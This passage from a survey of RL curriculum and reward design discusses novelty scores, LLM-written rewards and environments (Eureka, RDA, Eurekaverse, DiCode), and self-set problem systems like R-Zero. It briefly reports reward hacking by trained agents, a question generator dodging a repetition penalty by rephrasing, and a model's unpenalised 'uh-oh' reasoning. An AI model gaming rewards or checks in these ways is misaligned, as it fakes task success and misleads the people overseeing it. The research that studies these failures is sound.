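Even a perfect regret estimate wouldn't prevent the stagnation that Beukman and colleagues described. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, therefore add a second score for novelty. Their program fits a statistical model to the situations the student has recently been in and the actions it took there. When the student attempts a new level, the program calculates how probable each of its situation–action pairs would be under that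 model:

novelty = −average of log p(situation, action)

If the parcel robot has practised on flat floors, its movements on a ramp will have low probabilities, so the ramp gets a high novelty score. A warehouse with different walls may get a low score if the robot drives much as before. This works better than comparing layouts, since two layouts that look different can give the robot the same experience.

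Teoh and colleagues report that adding novelty to level replay and ACCEL improved performance in three kinds of environment. Novelty might also help with coverage errors by introducing unusual levels. But unfamiliar experience isn't always useful, and someone still has to decide how much to weight novelty relative to regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested diversity or learnability as a defence against goal misgeneralization.

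### Letting people supply the order

Most of these methods search for a useful order automatically. In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) let a designer supply the order and use an algorithm to decide where to spend the training time. The designer gives a rule for making any level harder. Each sequence of mazes starts with an empty room, and each step adds one to five blocks, up to a total of 60. The program moves to the next maze only when the student does well enough on the current one, and it abandons the sequence after too many failures. Later in training, it can switch to a second stage that concentrates on areas with high estimated regret.

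After equal numbers of updates, the students gave these results:

| Test | Random sampling | Level replay | ACCEL | Liu and Chen's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random mazes solved | 95.0% | 97.7% | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 random terrains solved by a two-legged walker | 1% | 2% | 4% | 11% |

On ten difficult hand-made mazes, the new method averaged 98 percent, while ACCEL and level replay averaged about 80. ACCEL's average over the middle half of its results was nearly perfect, so most of its deficit must come from a minority of bad results.

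In the mazes, the program never reached the second stage. The gains there came from following the designer's rule and waiting for the student to master one maze before making it harder, without using regret. ACCEL doesn't wait for mastery. For the walker, the two stages together worked better than either alone.

This division of labour makes sense when people know what makes a task hard. More blocks usually make a maze harder, and Liu and Chen report that their method tolerates some errors in the order. But obvious measures of difficulty can be misleading. Rutherford and colleagues found that the most learnable JaxNav levels involved a lot of turning and weaving between obstacles, which the number of walls and the length of the route didn't fully capture. A designer who ordered those levels by their number of walls could easily get the order wrong.

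People also have to decide how much of the training the curriculum should control. In *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task*, the curriculum normally chose the starting position for 30 percent of a robot arm's attempts at a cabinet task. When the researchers raised this to 50 percent, the average success rate was 55 percent, significantly worse than with no curriculum (p = 0.044). When they lowered it to 10 percent, the success rate was 69 percent, not significantly different from training without the curriculum. The p-value for the 50 percent setting is just below the usual threshold, and the researchers tested several variations, so chance could explain part of the result.

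### Automatic curricula against hand-made ones

None of these results shows whether an algorithm designs a better curriculum than a person would. Rutherford, Mead, Liu and Chen and their colleagues compared their methods with random sampling and other automatic methods. In *Autonomous Curriculum Design via Relative Entropy Based Task Modifications*, Satici, Wang and Roberts (2025) compared their method with random curricula, training directly on the target task, and an existing automatic rule.

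The few direct comparisons mostly test only part of a designer's job. Matiisen and colleagues' automatic *Minecraft* schedule roughly matched a hand-tuned one, and it spares the designer the tuning. But both schedules used human-designed tasks, so the result doesn't show whether a person or an algorithm would choose better tasks.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) tested only when to move from one phase of a curriculum to the next. On three simulated control tasks, the automatic switch did at least as well as switching after an eighth, a third or half of the training time, and it reached good solutions sooner. A designer who watched the learner would probably have chosen a better time than the worst of these. On one harder task, the automatic rule switched late or never, and the learner failed.

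In *Automated Curriculum Design for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning*, Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic curriculum with 36 volunteers, who had to learn an unfamiliar skill using a robotic device worn on the hand. An algorithm estimated each person's hidden skill level and planned the practice accordingly. Volunteers learned about 23 percent faster with this curriculum than with random practice, and about 17 percent faster than with a curriculum based on a rule of thumb about their performance. The rule of thumb was therefore only slightly better than random practice, so it may not represent what a good physiotherapist would do.

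The largest reported advantage comes from *AURA* (2025), a system in which language models design the training. On one walking task, it scored 130 percent higher than a baseline designed by a human expert. It did worse when it started from the expert's reward function than when it started from scratch. But AURA writes rewards as well as curricula, so its advantage can't be attributed to the order of tasks alone. The result also comes from a single task, and another expert might have designed a stronger baseline.

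In Zeng and colleagues' wall-climbing experiment, only the human designers could respond to the learner. A fair test would give human designers and automatic methods the same set of possible tasks, the same information about the learner and the same amount of training, and would count the designers' working time. It would also need several designers, since two users in that experiment got quite different results.

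Beating random sampling doesn't show that an automatic curriculum is better than a hand-made one, because hand-made curricula have beaten it too. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), researchers designed five stages, from simple reaching to crowded scenes with several possible goals, and set the success rate required to leave each of the first four. Replacing the stages with random sampling lowered success by 4.4 percent and made the task take 14.7 percent longer. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), an automatically generated sequence of six environments led to 100 percent success, while random sequences averaged 63 percent at best.

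The two figures come from different tasks with different random baselines, so they don't show that automatic curricula help more. Liu and Chen's random sampling solved 95 percent of new mazes but only 1 percent of new terrains, so the room for improvement depended mostly on the environment. In the model-driven study, sorting the random sequences from simple to complex raised their success only slightly, so at least for that task, choosing the right environments mattered more than ordering them.

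## Language models as designers of rewards and curricula

The automatic teachers described so far mostly choose among tasks and levels that people defined. A language model can take over more of the designer's work, such as naming the subtasks, writing the reward code and inventing new kinds of level. It learned from text that people wrote, so it may repeat their mistakes, but it can try far more designs than a person has time for.

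### Eureka: trial and error by machine

Nearly all of the practitioners that Booth and colleagues surveyed designed rewards by trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated that process with OpenAI's language model GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward function.
2. It writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
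3. A separate policy trains on each one, and the program scores the result with the task metric.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, along with a record of how each of its parts and the task metric changed during training.
5. It writes 16 revised versions, and the cycle repeats.

With five rounds in each of five separate runs, the system could try up to 400 reward functions for a single task.

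Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks, 20 of which required a pair of robot hands, and compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. The paper reports that Eureka outperformed the human-written rewards on 83 percent of tasks. That figure seems to include ties, because the detailed results show Eureka doing at least as well on 24 of the 29 tasks, which is 83 percent. The comparison also sets the best of Eureka's many candidates against one human reward per task, although the learning algorithm used settings that suited the human rewards.

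Eureka's rewards mostly had little in common with the human ones. When GPT-4 started from a human reward, the result was better than both the human reward and Eureka's own on every task tested. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter, such as the distance between hand and object, but are worse at turning them into a reward. That fits the experiment with the hungry agent, where half the participants failed even though they had only four numbers to choose. Eureka's results don't show that people rarely leave out relevant quantities, because a simulator's code already lists the ones a designer could use.

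### RDA: looking at what the robot does

Eureka's training records contain only numbers, such as success rates, which can be the same for a robot that pushes a box to its destination and one that throws it there. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces RDA, which also examines images of the robot. RDA uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into subtasks and write reward functions with a part for each subtask. After training, GPT-5 looks at three attempts by each policy, scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, and describes what went wrong. RDA keeps the reward function with the highest average score, and GPT-5 may reword one subtask before revising the code.

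In one test, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a destination while keeping contact with it. An early reward function produced a humanoid that leaned its torso against the package. GPT-5 detected this from images and changed the subtask to require contact with both hands. It also multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so moving the package earned nothing if either hand scored 0.

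Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka and with rewards written by people on 12 tabletop tasks from a benchmark called ManiSkill and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench:

| | RDA | Eureka | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill: success rate | 90% | 87% | 74% |
| ManiSkill: alignment with the instruction | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| HumanoidBench: success rate | 42% | Slightly higher | 8% |
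| HumanoidBench: alignment with the instruction | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

GPT-4.1 rated five videos of each policy, four times each, on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well they followed the instruction. These ratings were the measure of alignment. On the package task, the humanoid trained on Eureka's reward threw the package. Lee and colleagues conclude that Eureka frequently produces misaligned rewards, though the evidence comes mainly from the four humanoid tasks. The gap was small on the tabletop tasks.

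No people rated the videos. Lee and colleagues used a different model as the judge to reduce bias, but RDA had also selected its rewards by an AI model's ratings of the robot's behaviour, so it was searching for something close to what the test measured. Eureka had selected its rewards by success. The scoring scale is also unclear. Lee and colleagues report dividing the ratings by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, but they report a score of 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task.

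The benchmarks' developers wrote the human rewards. Lee and colleagues call this expert work but don't report how long it took. HumanoidBench had no written instructions, so Lee's team wrote them for this study. The developers had never seen the instructions that GPT-4.1 used to judge the results, so the low alignment scores are weak evidence about their skill. The low success rate is better evidence against the human rewards. Even so, RDA could choose from 40 candidates for each humanoid task, using 240 to 360 hours of graphics-processor time.

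Further tests on two of the tasks separated the effects of RDA's parts. Adding the visual inspection to a Eureka-style system raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Splitting the task into subtasks then raised alignment only to 0.84, but it raised the success rate from 83 to 100 percent. When the full system generated one candidate reward function per round instead of eight, it succeeded only 20 percent of the time.

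Like participant P25, GPT-5 also made the familiar human mistake of rewarding the robot for staying in states that looked promising. Its first reward function for plugging a charger into a socket gives up to 6.8 at every step for holding the charger close to the socket and in line with it. Plugging it in adds 8. If the attempt continues afterwards, the arm keeps receiving the extra 8, so plugging in is the better choice. But if success ended the attempt, holding the charger just outside the socket could bring a discounted total of up to 6.8/(1 − 0.95) = 136, using the discount factor of 0.95 set for these tasks, compared with about 15 for plugging it in at once.

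In the basketball task, the humanoid had to catch a ball and throw it into a goal. Lee and colleagues consistently found that this kind of reward, given for catching, discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw. Visual inspection can detect such a failure, but RDA's revisions didn't reliably fix it.

### Measuring what a reward encourages

Urgun and Gungor give the language model more direct evidence. For their two-chef cooking game, they wrote a diagnostic program that replays a recorded moment twice, once with a chef picking up a soup and once with the chef standing still. The program then subtracts the second reward from the first. If the soup is worthless, the difference should be negative, but under the game's built-in bonuses it was +5.

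An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol used these measurements to revise the reward step by step:

| Reward function | Worthless pick-up, compared with standing still | Task return in one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | +5.00 | 2.0 |
| Penalties for invalid cooking and pick-ups | −0.50 | 0.0 |
| Shared credit for placing ingredients added | +0.01 | 110.7 |
| Pick-up corrected, and supplier credited for valid soups | −0.01 | 128.7 |

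Once the bad incentive was removed, the chefs delivered nothing. They began to cooperate only when the chef who supplied the ingredients got part of the credit for placing them.

The final, repaired reward function averaged 87.2 in five new training runs. It had been selected on the basis of a single run that scored 128.7, so some decline was likely. The reward from an otherwise identical agent without the diagnostic program averaged 37.3, and the one from a Eureka-style loop averaged 65.1. The human baseline averaged 65.6. It split the game's built-in bonuses equally between the chefs, so it must have taken little effort to design, but five runs were too few to establish that the repaired reward was better. With twice as much training, the Eureka-style reward nearly caught up, averaging 163.1 compared with 168.0 for the repaired one. The reward from the agent without the diagnostic program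 averaged only 101.9, because two of its five runs produced almost no return.

A further test confirmed how much it matters which chef gets the reward. Each time a chef put an ingredient in the pot, the repaired reward function gave 4.5 to that chef and 1.5 to the supplier. When Urgun and Gungor gave all 6 to the chef at the pot, the average return fell by about 68, to 0.4. This mistake doesn't fit neatly into any of the five kinds of error, because the designer has found the right step and set the right total reward but given it to the wrong learner.

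### Writing the training environments

Language models can also write a robot's training environments. *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents Eurekaverse, a system in which the language model GPT-4o writes obstacle courses for a four-legged robot as computer programs. In each of five rounds, eight policies train on separate sets of courses. The system tests all eight on every course written so far and usually continues with the best. GPT-4o then receives the courses that policy trained on, with figures such as its success rate, and writes a variation on each course. A full run took about a day on eight graphics processors and cost roughly $15 in GPT-4o fees.

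The human-designed courses came from an earlier robotics project on the same kind of parkour. Robots trained on them learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. On 20 simulated test courses, robots trained with Eurekaverse reached nearly two more goals on average. The Eurekaverse policy also did better in most trials on a real robot, and the policy trained on the human-designed courses damaged the robot on a ramp.

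Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison leaves out the time and training that went into designing the human courses, an omission that favours the human side. But the human courses were few, and nobody revised them as this robot progressed. The earlier project also used a robot with stronger motors. The result shows that an adaptive set of courses can beat a fixed one, but a human designer who watched the robot train might have adapted the courses too.

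GPT-4o needed information about the robot's progress. When the researchers told it only to make each round harder, the robot improved at first and then got worse, because the courses no longer matched what it could do. This ordering error resembles the algebra teachers' misjudgement of what their students would find difficult. Varied courses that didn't adapt to the robot also worked less well than the full method, as did the first or last round's courses alone.

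*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* confirms this in Craftax, a complex survival game. Its system, DiCode, asks a language model to write new versions of the game world. The model can give the player better equipment, put resources nearby or weaken the enemies, and then remove this help in later levels. The researchers trained a player with several versions of the system and tested it on the ordinary game:

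| Training | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.6 |
| Earlier levels to build on chosen at random | 46.4 |
| Much smaller language model | 44.4 |
| Model sets each level's goal but can't change the world | 42.8 |
| Ordinary game only, no curriculum | 41.6 |
| Model sees neither earlier levels nor the player's results | 41.1 |

The language model's curriculum was no better than having none unless the model received the player's results. With that feedback, the player learned some skills that it otherwise never acquired. For example, it defeated a gnome warrior in 15 percent of games, while players trained with the other methods never did.

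The other automatic curricula in this study could only choose among randomly generated maps, and couldn't equip the player or change the rules. DiCode's lead therefore comes partly from having more kinds of level available. The study didn't include a curriculum designed by a person who had the same freedom.

### Models that set their own problems

Some systems use a language model as both teacher and student. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model invents programming problems and then trains on them. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output, one of which is hidden. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write the program. The researchers run the code to check the answers.

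The model also earns a reward for inventing a useful problem. If p is its success rate on the problem, the reward is 1 − p, except that a problem it never solves earns 0. A problem that it solves in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, while one that it solves half the time earns 0.5. The rule therefore favours the hardest problems that the model can sometimes solve, whereas learnability peaks at a success rate of one half.

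Performance rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. On a combined measure of coding and mathematics, the method scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-curated problems. But running the code can confirm only that an answer is correct. During training, one model occasionally produced worrying passages of reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment", and the reward did not discourage them.

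Mathematics questions in ordinary language have no such checker. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced it with a vote. They started with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them:

1. The Challenger writes a question, and the Solver answers it ten times.
2. The most common answer becomes the official one, whether or not it is correct.
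3. The Challenger earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that match the official one, minus a penalty for repetition. Before the penalty, a question with five matching answers earns 1 and one with nine earns 0.2.
4. The Solver trains on new questions for which three to seven of its ten answers match.

A model with 4 billion parameters raised its average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, but fell to 46.5 after the fourth. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, started to decline after the first round.

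### Why self-set problems get worse

Huang and colleagues expected the filter in step 4 to remove badly written questions, since the Solver's answers to these would be inconsistent. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found that the filter was more likely to remove valid questions than flawed ones. They had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, check samples of R-Zero's questions for contradictions, missing conditions and other flaws. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, 27.6 percent were valid.

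A possible explanation is that the Challenger's reward is highest when about half the answers agree, which can happen because a question is hard or because it has no definite answer. Huang and colleagues made a means-as-ends error when they rewarded disagreement as a sign of suitable difficulty, because training then pushed the Challenger towards disagreement of any kind.

To test whether the invalid questions did harm, Li and colleagues trained the same model separately on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. One was the original, and in the other GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the 507 invalid questions. The model averaged 46.5 on the mathematics tests after training on the original set and 49.9 after training on the repaired set. Invalid questions therefore explain at least part of the decline.

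The questions also became less varied. Three types of question made up 59.5 percent of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so the Challenger could avoid much of it by rephrasing the same problem. The program counted the most common type as 22 separate groups. This resembles a coverage error, except that the tasks became alike during training instead of starting out that way.

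The official answers also became less reliable. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) compared such answers with ones verified by people, in a similar system that explored freely, and found that their accuracy fell from 83 percent in the first round to 65 percent in the fifth. Giving the system a memory raised the fifth-round figure to 72 percent, but the test scores of the system with memory also peaked in that round and then declined. In *VisPlay* (2025), where a model writes its own questions about images, estimated accuracy fell from 72 to 61 percent while the model's own performance was still improving. The questions were also getting harder, and a model can evidently keep improving for a while despite some errors in the answers.

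Not every system has declined. *MM-Zero* (2026), in which the model also generates the images, reports that performance was still rising in the fifth round, though five rounds may be too few to reveal a slower decline. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents on questions they set themselves, and reports that they match or exceed agents trained with human supervision.

Before the cycle begins, Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, trains the Solver to reject invalid questions. It discards a question if more than half of nine responses call it invalid. A fixed copy of the original model also compares each question with eight others, and the Challenger earns no reward for a question that matches any of them. If 10 percent of the questions are of the same type, a question of that type has about a 43 percent chance of matching none of the eight (0.9⁸). At 30 percent, the chance falls to 6 percent.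 After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 5.8 points above its starting model on the mathematics tests, while R-Zero scored 11.6 points below.

R-Quest's improvement depends on an outside model, GPT-5.6-Sol, which labelled the examples that taught the Solver to recognise invalid questions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) also relies on outside help, showing the Challenger a few examples written by people.

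### What people still decide

Even the systems that train without human-written problems rely on rules that people wrote:

| System | What the language model produces | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Reward functions | Task description, simulator, task metric |
| RDA | Subtasks, reward functions, ratings of behaviour | Instruction, simulator, rules for rating |
| Urgun and Gungor's method | Reward functions | Diagnostic program, task reward |
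| Eurekaverse | Obstacle courses | Reward function, an example course |
| DiCode | Worlds, rules and goals for each level | The game and its rewards, the first levels |
| Absolute Zero | Programming problems and solutions | Three problem formats, reward rules, code checker |
| R-Zero | Questions and official answers | Reward rules, filter, repetition penalty |

Some of these decisions matter as much as the language model's own. In DiCode, for example, the game already rewards easy things such as eating and collecting resources. Without a further incentive, the player would collect those rewards and ignore the goal of each level. The language model then couldn't distinguish a level that was too hard from one whose goal the player had ignored. The researchers therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the player's average return on the ordinary game.

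People also supplied the curriculum for Eureka's best-known result, a simulated hand that spins a pen. Ma and colleagues divided the training into two stages. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random positions, then to move it through the sequence of positions that make up a spin. Eureka wrote the reward, but a hand trained on the full task from the start couldn't complete a single spin.

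The task metric can also be incomplete. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's automatic feedback with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. They then showed 20 people videos of this humanoid and of one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the one trained with human comments, which ran a little more slowly but looked safer and more stable.
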